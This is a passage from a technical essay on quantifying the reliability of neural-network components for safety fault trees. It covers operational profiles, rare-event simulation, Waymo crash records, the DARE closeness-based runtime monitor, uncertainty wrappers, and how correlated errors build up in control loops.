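| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR10 (small colour images) | Normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR10 | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Adversarial training means training a network on images altered to provoke errors. On CIFAR10, it nearly doubled the ordinary test error but cut the estimated λ by more than two-thirds, so the network with the lower test error had the higher estimated λ.

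The gap between the columns is a serious problem for a fault tree. If the data represent the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues assume, the ordinary test error is a fair estimate of λ. In the first example, that error is almost four times their 97.5 per cent upper bound of 0.4899 per cent. They attribute the difference to the network's robustness. Another likely reason is the voting in empty cells, which hides errors. For MNIST, the estimate uses 70,000 regions, as many as there are images in the whole data set, and 60,000 of those images were used for training. An analyst who needed a number for a basic event would do better to start from the ordinary test error and use the cell results to look for fragile regions.

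Dong and colleagues plot λ for the underwater vehicle but don't state its value. After adversarial training, the estimated λ improved, but average precision, a standard score for object detectors, fell from 0.917 to 0.854 on test images. On a real ground robot that recognised traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the score from 0.988 to 0.801, and they warn that such a large loss of accuracy can make the network less reliable overall.

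The method also assumes that inputs within a cell are equally likely, that the cell estimates are independent, and, for images, that uncertainty comes mainly from sampling a limited number of regions. Dong and colleagues discuss these assumptions. The assumption of equal likelihood matters most for a camera, because dirt or low sun changes neighbouring pixels together, unlike random pixel noise.

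### Successors that allow for an uncertain profile

Later work keeps the weighted sum but uses larger categories and treats the weights as uncertain. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced HIP-LLM, the method used in the GPT-4o comparison. The task mixes in that comparison were illustrative because nobody had measured how often users request each kind of task.

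*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides demands into groups of similar difficulty and estimates each language-model agent's failure probability in every group. It then combines the agents according to the logic of the workflow, much as a fault tree combines basic events, and averages over the operational profile. To estimate the profile, it uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each group's share of demands. If mₖ of M recorded demands belong to group k, the expected share lies between

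mₖ / (M + s) and (mₖ + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight of the prior, often 1 or 2. Take a log of 1,000 tank fillings, none of them with foam. With s = 2, the expected share of foamy fillings lies between zero and 0.2 per cent. A simple count would give zero, and the analyst would then drop foam from the calculation even if the network misread every foamy image.

This work estimates a failure probability for a system with learned components, using test results, usage data and the combination logic. In its case study, however, a demand is one chemical substance for the agents to assess rather than an occasion on which a control loop must act. Estimating a failure frequency for a control loop would also require the hazard analysis and the demand rate.

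### Sums over triggering conditions

In automated driving, engineers can use the triggering conditions of ISO 21448, such as low sun or heavy rain, as the groups. The frequency of hazardous behaviour is then

f = sum of eⱼ × P(failure | condition j)

where eⱼ is the exposure, the number of times per hour that the vehicle meets condition j. This table applies the sum to a pedestrian detector, with invented numbers:

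| Condition | Pedestrians per hour | Probability of a miss | Misses per hour | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 5 | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Low sun | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 30,000 |
| Heavy rain | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,500 |

The total is 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, and heavy rain contributes more than half of it. The last column applies the zero-failure bound to each row. Engineers can support the figure for heavy rain with 1,500 tests if they stage them or seek out rain, whereas ordinary driving would take 1.5 million hours to provide that many. Clear daylight needs 30 million tests, so dividing the problem by condition helps much more with rare conditions than with the common one.

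The conditions must not overlap, or the sum will include some cases twice. If a pedestrian appears in rain with the sun low, the analyst has to assign the case to one row or add a row for the combination.

Unlisted conditions are harder to deal with. If a million recorded encounters all fitted the list, the zero-failure upper bound is three unlisted encounters per million. An analyst who assumes that the detector fails in all of them has to add 5 × 3 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, over four times the total for the listed conditions. This assumption may be far too pessimistic, but replacing it would require evidence about how the detector behaves in unfamiliar situations.

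### Rare-event simulation

Engineers can simulate millions of demands without waiting for them to occur in operation, but plain random simulation is inefficient when failures are rare. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common in the tests than in operation and corrects for this afterwards. In a simulation of the tank, engineers could put foam on the glass in half of the fillings instead of one in 2,000. They would then count each failure in foam as 1/1,000 of a failure, because foam appears 1,000 times too often. The method works well if they know which conditions cause failures. If they concentrate on foam and most failures come from glare, the estimate can be very inaccurate.

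Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into more likely stages. Engineers first simulate many fillings and keep those in which the liquid rises slightly above its band. They copy these runs, continue them with new random disturbances, and keep those that reach a higher mark, until some runs overflow. The probability of overflow is the product of the stages:

P(overflow) = P(first mark) × P(second mark | first mark) × … × P(overflow | last mark)

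Six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give an overall probability of 10⁻⁶. Under ideal conditions, about 32,000 runs are enough to estimate this with a 10 per cent standard error, compared with 100 million without the stages.

Dong and colleagues used this technique to search for misclassifications near individual images. Around one MNIST image, they estimated that uniform random pixel noise causes an error with a probability of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹, so plain sampling would need more than 10¹⁸ attempts to find one. The estimate covers only this kind of noise around a single image, so it doesn't imply that the network will fail that rarely in use.

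Every simulation method estimates the failure probability in the simulator. Let δ be the share of real demands for which the real outcome would be a failure but the simulated one would not. Then

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + δ

If engineers compare 3,000 real fillings with simulations of the same fillings and never find such a discrepancy, they can only conclude that δ is at most about 10⁻³. Even with a simulated probability of 10⁻⁹, the upper bound on the sum remains about 10⁻³. To claim a smaller δ, they need a separate argument that the simulator is accurate, for example because it calculates the flow of liquid from well-tested physical laws. This is easier to argue for the flow than for the appearance of foam. Dong and colleagues also require a simulator with justified fidelity, enough coverage of scenarios and at least some real-world testing.

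### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide one of the largest operating records for systems with learned components. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its crash rates and compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports the latest update, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver to the end of June 2026. The company claims 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious or fatal injuries.

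Waymo's data through March 2026 cover 220.6 million miles and are more detailed. The crash counts in this table are calculated from the published rates and reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes (approximate) | Per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 156 | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 13 | 0.06 | 1.11 |
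| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Data on serious-injury crashes are sparse. For 156 crashes, the 95 per cent interval for the expected number runs from about 133 to 183, but for three crashes it runs from 0.6 to 8.8, a fourteenfold range. This interval is still low enough to show a lower rate than the human benchmark, which corresponds to about 50 crashes over the same distance, but it gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The June figures also imply about three serious crashes.

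Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Supporting a claim of at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles would require 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 14 million hours to drive. Even with no serious crash in that time, the upper bound would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the band for safety integrity level 2. A record of this size cannot support the stricter levels by itself.

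These crash rates also aren't failure rates for the cars' neural networks, because they cover the whole system, including its sensors, brakes and remote staff, and include crashes that other people caused. An Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes the one death in federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Conversely, the rates leave out network failures that don't lead to a crash, such as failing to detect a pedestrian who steps back in time.

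Waymo's record applies to a particular operational profile. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the areas covered have practically no snow, that the comparison excludes motorways, and that it cannot adjust for every difference, such as the time of day. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared crash rates over about 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. However, Clubic reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent above the human rate.

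*Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the institute's president, David Harkey, considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. It also cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that aggregated safety dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases. His objection matters for calculating failure frequencies because a pooled crash rate does not show which conditions produced the crashes.

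### What retraining does to past evidence

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software and hardware versions. It explains that separating them would reduce statistical power and that the study measures the overall effect of its service. Combining them is reasonable for a historical comparison, but the zero-failure bound applies only to a single unchanged component.

Waymo's last two data updates show how much evidence might be lost if a new version were judged only on its own record. Between the two updates, Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles, and the implied number of serious crashes stayed at three. If a new version had taken over at the beginning of April, its own record would support a rate of at most 0.06 serious crashes per million miles. That is below the human benchmark of about 0.2, but more than five times the pooled estimate of 0.011. The finding of no new serious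 crashes is also provisional, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report.

The loss is greater for a single plant. If engineers retrain the tank's network every month, each version handles about 1,460 fillings. A month without failures supports an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³ on the failure probability per filling, but the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour requires 5 × 10⁻⁶. After ten years and 120 versions, the engineers would still have only one month's evidence about the current version.

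After retraining a component, engineers can recover some of the evidence gathered on the previous version by running the new version on recorded images. If it reads them all correctly, it has passed the same test as its predecessor, provided that the images were not used in the retraining. Engineers are often tempted to retrain on these images, especially the difficult ones, so they need to set some operating data aside in advance.

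Recorded images whose correct readings nobody knows are useful too. The new version can fail on an input only if the old version also fails on it or the two give materially different outputs. Therefore

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability + probability that the versions differ

Engineers can estimate the last term by comparing the two networks' outputs, without judging which one is right. If the networks agree on 600,000 independent recorded fillings, the probability that they differ on a filling is at most 5 × 10⁻⁶. Useful retraining makes this harder because it is meant to change some outputs, and engineers must then check whether each difference is an improvement.

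Replay works less well for a learned controller. If the new version opens the valve further than the old one, the level rises faster and the next image differs from the recorded one. The engineers can then use the recording only to judge whether the first action was acceptable. To assess the rest of the filling, they need either a simulator, which has its own error δ, or new operating time.

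## Estimating reliability from distance to the training data

Tests and operating records give an average failure probability over an operational profile, but they don't show whether the network's output for the current input is correct. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and North Carolina State University tried to judge each output separately by measuring how close its input is to the training examples. They published a first version in 2023 as LADDR (Laplacian distributed decay for reliability) and developed it into DARE (Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation) in 2024. Both rely on the observation that neural networks usually perform well between their training examples and poorly beyond them.

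The method produces a score between 0 and 1 that resembles a probability of success. Engineers can also use the score in a runtime monitor that rejects low-scoring outputs, and there is better evidence for this use than for treating the score as a probability.

### From distance to a success rate

DARE starts with a kernel, a function that turns the distance between a new case x′ and a training example x into a closeness between 0 and 1. By default, Shorthill and colleagues use

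K(x′, x) = exp(−2D), where D² = sum over i of (1.61 × dᵢ / ℓᵢ)²

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two cases in feature i, such as a temperature, and ℓᵢ is the interpolation length that the user sets for that feature. A case identical to a training example has a closeness of 1. The constant 1.61 is −ln 0.2, so closeness falls to 0.2 at half an interpolation length from the example. The interpolation length is therefore the full width of the region that one example covers. *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* (Chen, Bao and Dinh, 2023) called this length the "extrapolation diameter", which describes it better.

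A single nearby example could be an outlier, so DARE averages the closeness over N nearby examples and multiplies the average by the network's performance on its training data, Q:

success rate r = Q × (K₁ + K₂ + … + K_N) / N

If three nearby examples have closeness values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the network gets 98 per cent of its training cases right, r is 0.98 × 0.7, or about 0.69.

The features can include the network's output as well as its inputs, so DARE can also check whether the output resembles those recorded for similar inputs. In the reactor case below, a coolant temperature of 520 °C and a flow of 350 kg/s are both similar to values in the training data. But if the network predicts a fuel temperature of 690 °C from them, the closeness is zero, because no training example combines those inputs with such a high fuel temperature.

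Engineers turn the score into a runtime monitor by choosing a threshold. The control system uses the network's output if r reaches the threshold and otherwise switches to a fallback that does not depend on the network. Shorthill and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, which they call arbitrary. They say this requires a case to lie, on average, within 50 per cent of the interpolation length of its neighbours. Their formula gives a stricter limit for a single feature, about 22 per cent.

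### The EBR-II test

The Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a sodium-cooled reactor. Its peak fuel temperature was hard to measure because the fuel bundle left little room for sensors, so Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to estimate it from the total coolant flow and the temperature in the upper plenum, the space above the core. The network is part of a larger system, described in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, that was designed to diagnose the reactor's state, predict the effects of possible actions and recommend one to the operators.

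All the data came from simulated accidents in which one of two coolant pumps slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. Shorthill and colleagues trained the network on 125 of these transients and tested it on three sets of 255 transients, each with 2,000 time steps over 200 seconds. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated temperature. The first set resembled the training data, the second reached hotter fuel temperatures (up to 728 °C, against 698 °C in training) and the third stayed colder. DARE used three neighbours and interpolation lengths of 20 °C for both temperatures and 20 kg/s for the flow. They set Q to 1, so the score depended only on closeness.

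| Test set | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong and rejected | Correct but rejected | Share of correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 383,643 | 0 | 80,130 | 46,227 | 10.8% |
| Hotter | 161,077 | 0 | 0 | 348,923 | 68.4% |
| Colder | 209,976 | 0 | 121,195 | 178,829 | 46.0% |

DARE accepted no wrong estimates in 1.53 million time steps, although the network alone was wrong in 16 per cent of the first set and 24 per cent of the third. It also rejected many correct estimates.

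The row for the hotter set can't be right. It implies that the network made no errors there, but the same publication lists 108,590 errors in that set for the network without DARE. Most likely, DARE rejected these errors and Shorthill and colleagues then counted them as correct estimates. In that case DARE rejected 240,333 of 401,410 correct estimates, or 60 per cent instead of 68. The two error counts for the first set, 80,130 and 80,310, also differ, apparently because two digits were swapped. For the colder set, the published F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false acceptances) for the network alone is 1.00, but the counts give about 0.86.

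Shorthill and colleagues also tuned the interpolation lengths on the training data to accept no errors there while rejecting as few correct estimates as possible. The tuned lengths were 26.8 kg/s for the flow and 22.8 °C for the plenum temperature. On the first test set, DARE then rejected only 6.8 per cent of the correct estimates, but it also accepted some wrong ones. The text gives their number as about 500, while the table gives a rate of 0.02 wrong estimates among those accepted. With roughly 400,000 correct estimates accepted, 500 errors would be a rate of 0.0012, and a rate of 0.02 would mean about 8,200 errors, 16 times as many. It is unclear from the publication which figure is right. Shorthill and colleagues conclude that users should choose somewhat shorter lengths than the optimum, to leave a margin.

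### How much zero accepted errors can support

The zero-failure bound from the previous section is 3/n after n independent successes. In the first set, the independent units are at best the 255 transients, because the time steps are a tenth of a second apart and consecutive temperatures are almost the same. The probability that a transient contains at least one accepted error is therefore at most 3/255, or about 1 in 85. It would be a mistake to count each of the 383,643 accepted time steps as independent, which would give a bound of about 8 in a million on the probability that an accepted estimate is wrong.

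Even this bound applies only to transients sampled the way the researchers sampled them, by varying how far and how fast one pump slows and how much the other speeds up. It does not cover accidents with a sodium leak or a blocked channel, and it applies to the simulator rather than the reactor.

DARE's acceptance rule gives a better argument for the result than the count does. With these settings, DARE can accept an estimate only if at least one training example lies within 4.3 °C of it in fuel temperature, within 4.3 °C in plenum temperature and within 4.3 kg/s in flow. If the true fuel temperature never differs by more than 5.7 °C between two cases with inputs that similar, an accepted estimate cannot be wrong by more than 10 °C, because it is within 4.3 °C of the example's fuel temperature, which is within 5.7 °C of the true value. Engineers could check this condition from the physics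 of heat transfer. It would be much harder to establish for a camera image, and it could fail in the reactor too if fuel temperature depends on how the transient developed as well as on the current readings.

The 2023 version of LADDR, however, accepted some wrong estimates in tests on the same simulated reactor, with a network that Chen and colleagues had deliberately left poor. It accepted 635 wrong estimates in one data set (4.4 per cent of all the estimates it accepted) and 400 in another (5.5 per cent).

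### From single outputs to a reliability figure

A risk analyst needs a probability that holds for future demands, but DARE scores an output only once it exists. Shorthill and colleagues first tried to bridge the gap with the standard reliability equation for hardware. They treated 1 − r as a hazard rate, the chance of failing on the next demand given survival so far, and obtained the reliability after u demands:

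R(u) = Q × exp(−(1 − Qμ)u)

where μ is the average closeness. With perfect training performance and a closeness of 0.95, the reliability after 100 demands is exp(−5), or 0.7 per cent. A network that works almost entirely on familiar inputs would be nearly certain to fail within ten seconds of the simulated transient.

Shorthill and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting the formula. The closeness changes from one input to the next, so the calculated reliability fluctuates, and it declines with use although software doesn't wear out. The second objection is mistaken, because even a component that never changes is less likely to get through 100 demands without a failure than to get through one. If the network really failed on 5 per cent of demands, it would survive 100 of them with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, which is close to what the formula gives. The formula's error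 is to treat a closeness of 0.95 as a 5 per cent chance of failure. It also multiplies by Q at the start, before the network has faced any demands.

Their replacement is simpler:

R = Q × (expected closeness)

This gives 0.95 in the example, regardless of the number of demands. The result is now a success probability for one demand, which is the right kind of quantity for a basic event, but the formula still treats closeness to the training data as a probability. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may be incomplete and recommend using the scores in real time instead.

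### Why closeness is not a calibrated probability

A score is calibrated if, for example, outputs that score 0.7 are correct 70 per cent of the time. The EBR-II counts show that DARE's score is not calibrated. In the colder set, 60 per cent of the 300,024 estimates that scored below 0.5 were correct, when fewer than half should have been. A calibrated score of 0.6 would mean four errors in ten, but every accepted estimate was correct.

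The score also depends on settings that have no effect on the network. If an estimate matches its neighbours in everything except a plenum temperature that differs by 2 °C, its closeness is 0.28 with an interpolation length of 5 °C and 0.72 with a length of 20 °C. Shorthill and colleagues offer four alternative kernels and find none of them generally better. One of these assigns a closeness of 1 everywhere within a fixed distance, so the estimate would score 1 at both lengths. An analyst who wanted a particular failure probability could get it by adjusting the length.

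In these tests the score was too pessimistic. It can also be too optimistic, which is more dangerous. If the tank's training labels are all 20 centimetres too low, as in the earlier example, the network's wrong readings agree with its training data and DARE gives them high scores. *Tutorial* (2019), an overview of reliable machine learning, distinguishes between whether a new case is close to the training data and whether the model was accurate on the training cases nearby. DARE measures this local accuracy only indirectly, by comparing the output with recorded answers. Q is an average over the whole training set, so a network that does well overall but badly in one part of the input range gets the same Q there as everywhere else.

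More features make the scores harder to interpret. If every feature differs from its neighbour by a tenth of the interpolation length, the closeness is 0.57 with three features and 0.36 with ten, so the same relative mismatch passes the threshold in one system and fails it in the other. The published reactor tests use three features. Chen and Bao write in *DARE*, the laboratory's page for the software, that the program is still at the alpha stage and that they have tested it only on feedforward networks and networks with a short-term memory.

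### Detecting drift

Closeness is more useful for showing that operating conditions have moved away from the training data. Shorthill and colleagues made the plenum temperature sensor drift upwards by 0.1 °C per second, once in steady operation and once during a loss-of-flow transient. In the transient, the drift contributed to 1,310 wrong estimates, and DARE rejected all of them, along with 376 of the 691 correct estimates.

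A fall in average closeness can indicate that a sensor needs calibration or that the plant has entered an unfamiliar state, but it doesn't show which. Drift is harder to detect when the false reading resembles the training data. For example, a plenum temperature reading that is 8 °C too high may match a training example from a different transient at the same flow. The network would then return that example's fuel temperature, and DARE could accept it with a high score. The published tests covered drift in only one sensor at a time.

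In *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions*, Manavi, Chen and Paglioni (2024) propose using each feature's variance to set how quickly closeness decays, which would leave less to the user's judgement. Wang, Lin and Dinh look for unfamiliar data in the same reactor application using the network's own uncertainty instead of distance. They report that this works if the uncertainty method and threshold suit the task.

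### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, developed the uncertainty wrapper, which derives failure probabilities from counted errors. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) introduced the method. The wrapper treats the learned component as a black box and sorts each input into a situation, using factors such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree defines the situations through a series of questions, and each leaf, or end point, groups inputs on which the component fails about equally often. Engineers then count the failures in each leaf on separate data and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) requires that this calibration data represent the intended use and that none of it be used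 to build the tree.

The wrapper's second part estimates the probability that the component is working outside its intended scope. For a traffic-sign reader trained for Germany, it could check the car's position. It can also measure how similar current inputs are to the development data, much like DARE's closeness. But here distance only helps decide whether the statistics apply, and the failure probability comes from the leaf.

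*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes wrappers for traffic-sign recognition with at least 200 calibration samples in each leaf and bounds at 99.9 per cent confidence. With no errors in n independent samples, the upper bound on the failure probability at that confidence is about 6.9/n, so a leaf with 200 samples can't support a bound below 3.4 per cent. A bound of 10⁻⁴ would need about 69,000 error-free samples in that leaf alone.

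The samples also have to be independent. Groß and colleagues calibrated on image series of 392 traffic signs, and made 28 versions of each series by simulating different combinations of weather, dirt and other defects. If a sticker makes the network misread a sign, the network may misread that sign in all 28 versions. The number of signs therefore limits the evidence, as the number of transients does for DARE.

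Successive images of one sign aren't independent either, because the same fog may obscure the sign in all of them. Groß and colleagues therefore let the wrapper use features of the whole series, such as how many earlier readings agree with the current one, and calibrate the combined reading directly.

Conformal prediction, a related technique, puts a range around each output that is designed to contain the true value in, for instance, 90 per cent of cases. The usual guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, whereas a plant has only one. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for the single predictor that engineers install. The difference matters when data are scarce. With 99 calibration cases, a predictor built for 90 per cent coverage has roughly a one in 20 chance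 of covering less than 85 per cent.

A fault tree needs a single failure probability that covers all situations. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) updates a failure estimate for each situation from operating data and weights it by how often the situation occurs. This is the sum over contexts from the earlier sections, with an explicit measure of ignorance added. Suppose the tank's network has read 998 fillings with clear glass correctly and has never met foam. With a weak prior that treats success and failure as equally likely, the expected failure probability is 0.001 for clear glass and 0.5 for foam, and the method marks the foam figure as pure assumption. If foam appears in one filling in 2,000, the weighted total is 0.00125. A pooled estimate would be 0.001 and would not show that foam was missing from the record. In a test on a pedestrian detector, the method revealed weak spots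 and data gaps that a single pooled estimate had hidden. The paper leaves the combination of several components to future work, so its result is an input to a system calculation.

### The monitor's errors in a fault tree

A runtime monitor adds two basic events to the tree, and they have opposite effects. Let p be the probability that the network's output is wrong on a demand, m the probability that the monitor accepts a wrong output, and q the probability that it rejects a correct one. Then

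probability that a wrong output reaches the loop = p × m

probability that the loop needs its fallback = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)q

A missed error is a failure of the safeguard, so it goes under an AND gate with the network's error. A false rejection is more like an initiating event, because it does no harm by itself but puts a demand on the fallback, which may fail.

The error rate published for LADDR and DARE, called "peril", is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, whereas m is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor accepts. In the first LADDR data set, the peril was 4.4 per cent, but the monitor accepted 635 of 4,719 wrong estimates, so m was 13.5 per cent. Using the peril as m would underestimate the missed errors threefold. For DARE after tuning, the two conflicting error counts give an m of 0.6 per cent or 10 per cent.

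In the tank example from the section on fault trees, foam and a low reading occur together in 5 of every million fillings, at two fillings an hour. Suppose a monitor accepts one in ten of these readings and wrongly rejects one correct reading in 1,000, and the fallback fails once in 1,000 demands. All these numbers are invented. Per hour:

| Cause | Calculation | Uncontrolled fillings per hour |
|---|---|---|
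| No monitor | 2 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Missed errors with the monitor | 2 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rejections followed by a failed fallback | 2 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The monitor reduces the total by 70 per cent, and false rejections now cause most of what remains. If engineers raise the threshold so that the monitor misses half as many errors but rejects twice as many correct readings, the total rises from 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. The best threshold therefore depends on the fallback, so engineers can't choose it from the monitor's test results alone.

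The analyst has to estimate m from the cases in which the network fails. The monitor and the network often use the same sensor and training data, so whatever causes an error in one may cause an error in the other. If the monitor catches 99 per cent of errors overall but few of those in foam, the analyst needs the figure for foam.

False rejections also come in clusters. In one hotter EBR-II transient, DARE accepted estimates only from about the first 25 seconds and rejected 92 per cent of all correct estimates. In a fault tree, this is one long demand on the fallback. It occurs during an accident worse than any in the training data, when operators most need to know the fuel temperature. Lin and colleagues' wider system also compares the reactor's observed response with the predicted one. If they differ too much, it alerts the operator and recommends an emergency shutdown.

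## How individual errors build up in a feedback loop

A control loop may act on hundreds of outputs before anything dangerous can happen. A failure probability for one output, whether from tests or a runtime monitor, therefore has to be converted into the probability that errors build up to a hazard. The conversion depends on how the process responds to errors and on whether errors occur one at a time or in runs.

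### Why an error rate is not a hazard rate

Most physical processes have inertia, which is why a single wrong reading did no harm in the tank example. Suppose the open inlet raises the level by one centimetre per second. The liquid then takes 150 seconds to rise from the top of its band to the rim. A correct reading during that time lets the controller close the inlet, so overflows are rarer than wrong readings.

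An error can change the inputs that follow. If a network steers a taxiing aircraft off the centre line, the camera then sees the taxiway from an angle that was uncommon in training, which makes another error more likely.

How much inertia helps depends on how errors are spread over time. Suppose an automatic brake fails to prevent a crash only if the detector misses an obstacle in ten successive frames, and that it misses 1 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is

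0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If a miss is followed by another miss 90 per cent of the time, the probability is

0.01 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.004

The two results differ by more than 17 orders of magnitude, yet both detectors would score 99 per cent on a test set of shuffled images. The second detector's misses come in runs that average ten frames and start about once every 1,000 frames. Designing the brake to tolerate more misses would barely help, because the probability of 20 misses in a row is still 0.0014.

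The figure of 0.004 applies to ten particular frames, such as the last ten in which braking could still prevent the crash. To get a frequency, the analyst multiplies this figure by the number of obstacles per hour, not the number of frames.

Real systems have similar thresholds. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a scenario called *Stopped Car Ahead*, in which the tracking software loses a car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. With the error rates above, 14 misses in a row would have a probability of 10⁻²⁸ if errors were independent and 0.0025 if they were persistent.

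### A requirement derived from independent frames

The same assumption can enter when engineers work backwards from a safety target to a requirement for the network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such a requirement for an aircraft system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs on the ground. Under its fault tree, the learned component may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The network processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six, so a failure requires at least seven misses.

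Pai treats the misses as independent and uses the binomial distribution:

P(failure) = sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12

where p is the probability of a miss in one image and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The target allows p to be as high as 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. At that value the formula gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a network that misses one image in ten appears good enough.

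The target would not be met if errors persisted from one image to the next. If a miss is followed by another 90 per cent of the time, the probability of missing all 12 images is 0.1 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.03. That is already more than 150 times the target, and the cases with seven to 11 misses would add to it.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated and so don't meet the independence condition. He defends the binomial model as a way to specify requirements and says that engineers must verify them on correlated data. This verification works only if they test the requirement for the whole approach to a sign, because a network can meet the requirement for single images and still miss far too many signs. The zero-failure bound implies that they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign.

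### Replacing the network with its confusion matrix

To calculate how errors affect a loop, the analyst has to model the process as well as the network. Modelling every possible camera image is impractical, so researchers replace the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table of how many times the network returned each estimate for each true state. Dividing each count by the total for its true state gives the probability C(y | s) that the network returns estimate y in state s.

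The calculation repeats four operations: draw an estimate from the probabilities for the current state, find the action the controller selects for that estimate, apply the action to a model of the process, and move to the new state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

P(s → s′) = sum of C(y | s) over all estimates y that lead the controller to s′

The result is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the probability of reaching a hazardous state within a given number of steps.

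*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) applies this method to a car on a road divided into 65 cells. If a pedestrian stands on the pavement beside cell 57, the car must stop in cell 56. At each step the classifier returns "pedestrian", "object" or "empty". In the paper's example matrix, the classifier labels a pedestrian as "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15.

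A car that starts in the first cell at a speed of ten cells per step has to slow down at every step to stop in time. Both "pedestrian" and "object" make it slow down, but only "pedestrian" makes it stop at the end. It therefore needs nine readings of either kind, followed by a correct one:

P(stop) = (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

The published value is 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The correct result means that the car fails to stop correctly in 91 per cent of approaches.

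Badithela and colleagues draw each reading independently, which is a pessimistic assumption in this case. If the classifier gave the same answer throughout an approach, the car would stop whenever that answer was "pedestrian", which has a probability of 67 per cent. Assuming independence underestimates how often long runs of both errors and correct outputs occur. It therefore underestimates the hazard if many errors have to occur together, but can overestimate it if one error is enough.

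Tuning the classifier to miss fewer pedestrians increased its false detections. The car became more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also for an object or an empty pavement.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. They divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, and built the confusion matrices from 11,108 images. The two hazards are moving more than 8 metres from the line and turning more than 35 degrees away from it.

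| True position | Images | Position estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% |

The network is least accurate near the edges, where an error matters most. Its overall accuracy of 62 per cent does not show this pattern, but the Markov chain includes it because each position has its own error probabilities. In this respect, the method accounts for how one error makes the next more likely.

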